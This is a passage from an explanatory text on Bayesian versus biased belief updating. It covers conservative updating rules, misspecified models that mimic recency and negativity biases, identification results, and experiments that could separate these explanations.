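Here $q$ is the agent's current belief, $x$ is the latest observation, and $B(q,x)$ is the result of updating $q$ on $x$ by Bayes' rule. The weight $\gamma$ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example to $1/n$ at the $n$th observation, so the agent updates less and less but never stops learning.

Suppose an option succeeds two thirds of the time, but the agent thinks the chance must be either 3/4 or 1/4. A Bayesian becomes certain of 3/4, the closer of the two, and keeps predicting success with probability 0.75. The conservative agent settles on a belief of 5/6 in the higher chance and 1/6 in the lower one, which gives a prediction of exactly two thirds. From there, Bayes' rule would raise its belief in the higher chance to 0.94 after a success and lower it to 0.63 after a failure, and these changes cancel out on average because successes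 are twice as common. If a bet that pays a dollar on success were sold for 70 cents, the Bayesian would keep buying it and lose about three cents a bet on average, while the conservative agent would refuse it.

Bervoets and colleagues prove that the conservative agent's predictions always approach those of the best weighted mixture of its candidate models, while a Bayesian agent's predictions approach those of the best single model. In another of their examples, both agents wrongly assume that diet and sleep are unrelated causes of good health. The conservative agent still learns to predict how diet, sleep and health occur together, but the Bayesian never does.

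The rule keeps some of its advantage even if it favours one kind of outcome. The table shows the long-run predictions of agents with the same two candidate chances of success, when the true chance is 0.667. The last row applies Bervoets and colleagues' formula to an agent with a negativity bias.

| Updating rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.750 |
| Grether's rule, with too little weight on evidence | 0.750 |
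| Conservative rule | 0.667 |
| Conservative rule, successes weighted a third more than failures | 0.727 |
| Conservative rule, failures weighted a third more than successes | 0.600 |

Both unequal rules end up closer to the truth than Bayes' rule. A larger imbalance can remove the advantage. If successes have three times the weight of failures, the prediction is again 0.75. Grether's rule does not help, because reducing the exponent on the evidence only makes the agent approach certainty more slowly. Overreaction can be worse than Bayes' rule, since beliefs may then swing wildly and never settle. An agent that keeps $\gamma$ constant never settles either, but if $\gamma$ is small, its beliefs stay close to the best mixture most of the time.

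Better predictions do not always mean better beliefs about which hypothesis is true. Suppose a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state and one third of the time in the other. A Bayesian agent that has the signal's meaning backwards, and thinks it appears 10% of the time in the true state, becomes certain of the wrong state. The conservative agent with the same mistake still gives the true state a probability of 7/24. But if both agents instead exaggerate the signal's reliability and think it appears 90% of the time in the true state, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the conservative agent never gives it a probability above 17/24.

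These results also describe only the long run, so they do not show which rule would serve a surgeon better over the first fifty cases. A Bayesian could predict just as well as the conservative agent by including every mixture of the candidates in its model from the start. Bervoets and colleagues show that the conservative agent's beliefs are identical to those of a Bayesian whose model changes after each observation, so whether the conservative agent's updating counts as non-Bayesian depends on which model an observer thinks it has.

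## When a biased memory and a Bayesian one predict the same actions

Behaviour that looks biased may come from an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly but has a different model of the world from the observer's. Both biases that Chan and colleagues wanted their memory to allow for can arise this way. In simple cases, an observer can work out what such an agent would have to assume.

### Recency as tracking a changing value

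Suppose an agent thinks that the value of an option drifts. Between trials the value changes by a random amount with variance $q$, and each outcome equals the current value plus noise with variance $r$. If both are Gaussian, the agent's posterior has a mean and a variance. Let $P$ be the variance just after an outcome. The drift raises it to $P+q$ before the next one, and Bayes' rule then moves the mean a fraction

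$$K=\frac{P+q}{P+q+r}$$

of the way towards the new outcome. The outcome also reduces the variance to $(1-K)(P+q)$, which equals $Kr$. After many trials, each outcome removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so $P$ settles at $Kr$. Putting this into the formula for $K$ gives

$$\frac{q}{r}=\frac{K^2}{1-K}$$

From then on, the posterior mean follows a delta rule with learning rate $K$. A rate of 0.3 requires $q/r$ to be about 0.13. If outcomes vary around the current value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the agent must think that the value itself shifts by about 3.6 points per trial.

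If the agent's initial uncertainty is already at its settled level, it uses this rate from the first outcome and needs to remember only one number, because its variance never changes. If it counts successes as 1 and failures as 0 and starts from 0.5, its estimates match those of the delta-rule agent in the five-outcome example, whatever the order of the outcomes. Its model of the noise is wrong, because successes and failures are not Gaussian, but it updates correctly given that model.

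If the true chance of success is fixed, both agents have a recency bias, but one has it only because it overestimates how quickly the world changes.

### Bad outcomes that carry more information

Exact updating can also produce a stronger reaction to bad outcomes than to good ones. Suppose an option is either good or poor. A good option has a bad outcome 10% of the time, and a poor one 50% of the time. A bad outcome divides the odds that the option is good by 5, while a good outcome multiplies them by only $0.9/0.5=1.8$. In log odds, the bad outcome moves the belief $\ln 5/\ln 1.8\approx2.7$ times as far as the good one. Starting from 50%, the belief falls to 17% after a bad outcome but rises only to 64% after a good one.

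This follows from the martingale property. At even odds, the agent expects a bad outcome 30% of the time, so its average belief can stay at 50% only if the rarer outcome moves its belief further. This stronger reaction to bad outcomes is not a negativity bias if the agent is right about the two kinds of option. But if good and bad outcomes are in fact equally informative, the agent has a negativity bias that comes entirely from its misspecified model.

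### How much a misspecified model can explain

The problem is much more general than these examples. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian updating if participants may understand an experiment in any way at all. Even overconfidence and a refusal to change one's mind can be Bayesian in this sense. But Bayesian updating can be tested when the procedure limits how participants can reasonably understand the experiment, for example because the experimenter generates the evidence during it.

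Suppose a participant becomes more confident that an urn is mostly blue whatever colour ball they see. If the experimenter drew the balls beforehand, the participant might suspect that the experimenter shows a ball only when the urn is mostly blue. Any ball would then be evidence that the urn is mostly blue. This suspicion is hard to maintain if the participant watches someone draw a ball in every round.

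How much a Bayesian explanation can cover therefore depends on which mistakes the observer allows. In the table, agents start with a 50% belief that an option is good and then see one outcome. Successes and failures are equally common. Each of the last three columns gives a possible pair of beliefs, one after a success and one after a failure.

| What the agent may be wrong about | Condition on the two beliefs | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
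|---|---|---|---|---|
| How informative each outcome is | They average 0.5 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Also how common each outcome is | One is above 0.5 and the other below | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Also which outcomes can occur | None | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The second row follows from a result that Bohren and Hauser (2024) prove for a wide range of signals in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. If the agent considers all the signals that can occur possible, and no others, then some misspecified model reproduces its updating whenever its prior lies strictly inside the range that its possible posteriors span. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives the equivalent condition that the prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors, with every weight positive.

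The weights provide a recipe for the model. If $b_o(s)$ is the agent's belief in state $s$ after outcome $o$, $p(s)$ is its prior and $w_o$ is the weight on that outcome, then the agent must think that

$$P(o\mid s)=\frac{w_o\,b_o(s)}{p(s)}$$

For the agent whose belief goes to 0.6 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, because $0.75\times0.6+0.25\times0.2=0.5$. It must therefore think that good options succeed 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, a Bayesian who knew them would go to 0.6 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. The agent is updating exactly, but from the wrong rates, which makes its reaction to failure look like a severe negativity bias.

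Bohren and Hauser's condition excludes some familiar errors. Suppose an agent follows Grether's rule with $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, starts with a belief of 90%, and gets a clue that is right 60% of the time. Its belief falls to 82% if the clue supports it and to 67% if the clue opposes it. Because both are below 90%, no model of the clue alone can make this agent Bayesian. But the condition assumes that the state is fixed. If the agent thought the state had a 19% chance of switching before the clue arrived, its belief would first fall to 75%, and Bayes' rule would then give the same 82% or 67%, so neglecting a prior can look identical to believing that the state changes.

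Molavi (2024), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, considers an observer with unusually good information. The observer sees the exact beliefs of many identical agents before and after they receive independent signals, but doesn't know what the agents think the signals mean. Molavi proved that these beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant $c$ such that, for every set of possibilities $E$,

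$$\bar\mu_1(E)\le c\,\mu_0(E)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior and $\bar\mu_1$ is the average posterior. With a finite list of possibilities, a large enough $c$ exists unless the agents come to give some probability to a possibility they had given none. If they started by giving every possibility some probability, any set of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule.

Molavi's condition is so weak because it allows agents to expect signals that never occur. In the example in the last column of the table, the agent thinks that a poor option has a 57% chance of breaking down completely and that a good one never breaks down. A success raises its belief in the option to 0.8. Even an ordinary failure raises it to 0.6, because the option has not broken down. If breakdowns never happen, the observer sees an agent that grows more optimistic whatever the outcome.

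*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), a later version of the work, identifies an exception for quantities that have no upper or lower limit. No misspecified model can produce a posterior with heavier tails than the prior, meaning one that makes values more and more probable relative to the prior the further out they lie. To test for this exception, the observer would need to know the agent's beliefs about very extreme values, which few experiments measure.

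All these results concern a single update. Many updates give the observer more evidence, provided one model must explain them all. Suppose an agent always moves halfway from its present belief to the Bayesian posterior, and gets clues that are right 80% of the time. If it starts out 50% confident that an option is good, its answers fit a model in which a favourable clue appears 65% of the time when the option is good and 35% when it is poor. If it starts at 90%, the figures are 77% and 47%. Bohren and Hauser confirm that no single model can represent this kind of underreaction at every prior. An observer who sees the same agent respond to the same clue from several starting points can therefore reject a Bayesian explanation with one fixed model.

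### What an agent expects to believe

Bohren and Hauser's main result uses another kind of evidence, the agent's forecast of its own future belief. The agent whose belief moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after a success or 0.2 after a failure can be Bayesian only if it gives success a 75% probability. If it says beforehand that success and failure are equally likely, its expected future belief is 0.4, which violates the martingale property that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals its present one.

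Bohren and Hauser prove that an updating rule and a forecast fit the same misspecified model if and only if the forecast averages to the prior and covers exactly the beliefs the agent could reach. For example, an agent with a prior of 0.5 that expects to end at 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability meets the first condition. But if a failure then takes it to 0.2, it has reached a belief it thought impossible, so no single model fits both the rule and the forecast.

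When both conditions hold, only one model fits, apart from differences that don't affect any belief. If only the updating rule is known, many models often fit. For example, suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 after a good outcome, stays at 0.5 after a neutral one and falls to 0.2 after a bad one. The agent could update this way whether it thinks neutral outcomes happen 10% of the time or 90% of the time.

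However, these two agents would act differently before the outcome. Suppose accepting a good option earns a dollar, accepting a poor one loses a dollar, and refusing costs nothing. Seeing an outcome before deciding is worth up to 27 cents to an agent that expects few neutral outcomes, but only 3 cents to one that expects many. The amount an agent pays to see an outcome can therefore reveal its forecast without anyone asking for it.

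People's forecasts of their own learning do not always match how they learn. Bohren and Hauser mention an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which participants learned from their past behaviour without bias but underestimated how much they would learn in future.

### Distrust of the evidence

These results show only that some model fits, and that model may be strange. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, argue that an observer should also be able to plausibly explain why the agent would hold that model. In their explanation, someone tells the agent how a source of evidence works, and the agent doesn't entirely believe the description.

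If $\sigma(s\mid\omega)$ is the stated probability of signal $s$ in state $\omega$, the agent applies Bayes' rule to

$$\tau\,\sigma(s\mid\omega)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid\omega)$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's own alternative account of the source and $\tau$ is its trust in the stated one. Suppose a seller says that reports on a product are favourable 80% of the time if it is good and 20% if it is poor. The buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller always supplies a favourable report. The buyer then expects favourable reports 90% of the time for a good product and 60% for a poor one. Starting from even odds, the buyer's belief rises to 0.6 after a favourable report and falls to 0.2 after an unfavourable one. These are the same beliefs as those of the agent with the apparent negativity bias, but the buyer has a sensible reason for them.

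Noor and Yang derive this formula from the agent's choices between bets. They start with conditions that together imply Bayesian updating on the stated account, then drop only the requirement that the agent's belief depend on the *ratios* of a signal's stated probabilities and not on how common the signal is. One condition they keep is that if the agent would prefer one bet to another whichever of two sources produced a signal, it must also prefer that bet when it doesn't know the source. The proof also requires at least four possible states and a sufficiently varied set of stated accounts, with $\tau$ and $\rho$ the same across all the accounts.

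An experimenter can test this explanation. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the agent's alternative account gives a certain signal a 10% chance in each of two equally likely states. The table compares two stated accounts of that signal. The signal favours the first state by four to one under both accounts, but it is ten times rarer under one of them.

| Stated chance of the signal in each state | Belief with complete trust | Belief with limited trust | Trust after the signal |
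|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 8% and 2% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rare signal makes the agent suspect the stated account is wrong, so the agent learns less from the signal. Grether's rule predicts the same belief in both cases because it uses only the ratio of the signal's probabilities in the two states. Noor and Yang report that Saeed tested this in 2026 and found that participants changed their beliefs less on average when a signal was rarer in both states. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not fully confident in the account they were given.

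Noor and Yang prove that distrust with a fixed alternative account cannot make an agent overreact to surprising signals from every source, although it can make the agent underreact to all of them if the alternative account is uninformative. An observer who found such general overreaction would have to reject this explanation, though a less constrained Bayesian model might still fit.

### Changed values and unseen evidence

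An agent that acts differently after a bad outcome may also have kept its beliefs and changed its values. Suppose a transplant centre thinks an operation will succeed with probability $p$, gains $G$ from a success and loses $L$ from a failure. It should accept when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{L}{G}$$

Suppose the centre puts the odds of success at 4 to 1 and considers a failure three times as bad as a success is good, so it accepts an offer. After a death, it refuses the next similar offer. The death may have halved its estimate of the odds to 2 to 1, or it may have doubled the weight the centre gives to a failure, perhaps because a regulator has started asking questions. Under a logistic rule that depends on the logarithms of these ratios, both changes reduce the probability of acceptance by the same amount.

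Inverse online learning fits one threshold to the whole record, so it cannot represent the second explanation. It must attribute every lasting change in the centre's policy to a change in the effect the centre perceives.

Other decisions can help distinguish the two. A centre that has come to fear failure more should also become warier of risky kidneys, while one that has only lost confidence in older livers should not. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a death might also shake the centre's confidence in its surgeons. In a laboratory, the experimenter can offer small bets with fixed payments on the outcome, so the participant's feelings about failure matter less.

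People who receive different evidence can also appear to use different updating rules. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, show how to calculate what an analyst can learn when nobody recorded which evidence each person received. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gets either a weak clue or a strong one. Bayesians end at 0.6 after the weak clue and 0.7 after the strong one, while people who overreact end at 0.7 and 0.8. If 30% of people end at 0.6, 50% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.8, the share of Bayesians could be anything from 30% to 80%, because the people at 0.7 might belong to either group.

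Even rough knowledge of the evidence narrows this range a lot. If the analyst knows that between 40% and 60% of each group received the weak clue, the share of Bayesians must be between 50% and 67%. If exactly half of each group received it, the share is 60%.

### One memory, many codes

When the observer learns the memory with a neural network, there is a further ambiguity. The network can store the same information in different numbers without changing any prediction. Let $g$ be any function that can be reversed. If the observer replaces each memory $m$ with $g(m)$, and the updating rule $f$ with

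$$f'(m',x,a,y)=g\big(f(g^{-1}(m'),x,a,y)\big)$$

then a decoder that first undoes $g$ will produce the same beliefs and the same actions as before. No record of behaviour can favour one of these versions over another, although the way the observer trains the network may do so.

How a network stores an estimate affects how biased its memory appears. Suppose a delta-rule agent with a rate of 0.3 has an estimate of 0.8. A success raises it to 0.86 and a failure lowers it to 0.56, so the failure moves the estimate four times as far. If the network stores the log odds of the estimate instead, the failure moves the memory only 2.7 times as far. If it stores the tenth power of the estimate, the success moves the memory slightly further than the failure does. An observer who compares distances inside a learned memory can therefore find almost any asymmetry. To measure bias, the observer has to compare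 changes in a quantity with a fixed meaning, such as the probability of accepting a particular offer.

Because a memory can be recoded, we also can't tell from its numbers alone whether it is a posterior. The delta-rule agent's single number determines the posterior for someone who thinks that values drift at the right rate, but not for someone who thinks they are fixed. A learned memory may also predict the agent's actions equally well whether it keeps or loses beliefs that never affect them.

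But recoding cannot change which histories lead to the same memory state. If the fitted model predicts different choices after an early failure than after a late one, it will do so however its memory is recoded. Experiments on the fitted network are therefore still informative.

### Experiments that can separate the explanations

The next table compares two agents that behave identically as long as they choose the same option on every trial. One makes exact Bayesian updates and believes that values drift. The other uses a delta rule with a fixed rate of 0.3. Each number shows how far the agent moves its estimate towards a new outcome.

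| Situation | Exact updating for a drifting value | Fixed delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same option on every trial, $q/r=0.13$ | 30% | 30% |
| Return to the option after ten trials with others, $q/r=0.13$ | 63% | 30% |
| Slow drift, $q/r=0.01$ | 10% | 30% |
| Fast drift, $q/r=1$ | 62% | 30% |

The agent that expects drift becomes less certain about an option while not choosing it, so it learns more when it chooses that option again. It also adjusts to the rate of change, if it knows that rate or has had time to learn it. An experimenter can test this by giving the same person some blocks of trials in which payoffs change slowly and others in which they change quickly.

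A person who adjusts correctly is unlikely to be using a fixed rule, but someone who doesn't adjust may still be a Bayesian who is certain that all payoffs drift at the same moderate rate, or that an option changes only when someone chooses it. The experimenter can make these explanations less plausible by explaining how the payoffs change and letting the person watch many examples beforehand.

Forecasts provide another test. Someone who thinks a value drifts should be less sure about distant outcomes than about the next one. With $q/r=0.13$ and a noise standard deviation of 10 points, the forecast's standard deviation should be about 12 points for the next outcome and 16 for the tenth. Someone who thinks the value is fixed should forecast equally wide ranges for both. If a participant gives equally wide ranges and still favours recent outcomes, a belief in drift cannot be the reason.

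An experimenter can separate negativity bias from a reasonable response to informative failures by reversing the task, so that good outcomes are the rare ones and happen 50% of the time with a good option and 10% of the time with a poor one. A Bayesian reacts 2.7 times as strongly to bad outcomes as to good ones in the original task, and 0.37 times as strongly in the reversed one. An agent that doubles the effect of every bad outcome on its log odds would have ratios of 5.5 and 0.73. The product of the two ratios is 1 for the Bayesian and 4 for the biased agent, so the experimenter can detect the doubling by comparing the tasks. This works best with reported beliefs, because a habit of repeating choices can distort the beliefs inferred from them.

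Reported beliefs also help distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values. If a surgeon gives the same estimate of survival before and after a death but starts refusing offers, the surgeon's values have probably changed. But reports do not show what model lies behind a belief. Molavi's observer cannot reject Bayes' rule even though it sees every belief perfectly.

Changing the order of the evidence is most useful when participants know that order is irrelevant. Sarnoff's participants were told that all the cards came from one deck, with replacement. A quarter to a third of them still showed order effects, which an observer could explain as Bayesian only by supposing that these participants did not believe the instructions.

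Sarnoff's other finding, that people's latest belief does not summarise the past, is harder to explain by supposing that they expect the deck to change, because a Bayesian who expected it to switch at a known rate would still need only its latest belief and the next card. Sarnoff also checked whether the finding arose only because participants had compared a sequence with a one-card problem. One group was given a prior of 0.6. Another began at even odds and saw a blue card that should have taken them to 0.6, and 60% of their answers were exactly 0.6. Both groups then saw equivalent cards. Beliefs became more extreme among people who had reached 0.6 themselves than among those who were given it, although the people who answered correctly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

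A Bayesian who was unsure how reliable the cards were would have to remember more than its belief about the deck, but this uncertainty predicts the wrong pattern of confidence. Suppose someone thinks that the majority colour makes up either 60% or 90% of each deck, with equal probability. After one blue card, they should be 75% sure of the blue deck. After two blue cards and one orange, they should be only 68% sure, because mixed colours suggest that the cards are less informative. Sarnoff's participants were instead more confident when the same net evidence came from more cards. A Bayesian explanation of their answers would need some other false assumption, which they kept even after the experimenter had told them how the cards worked.
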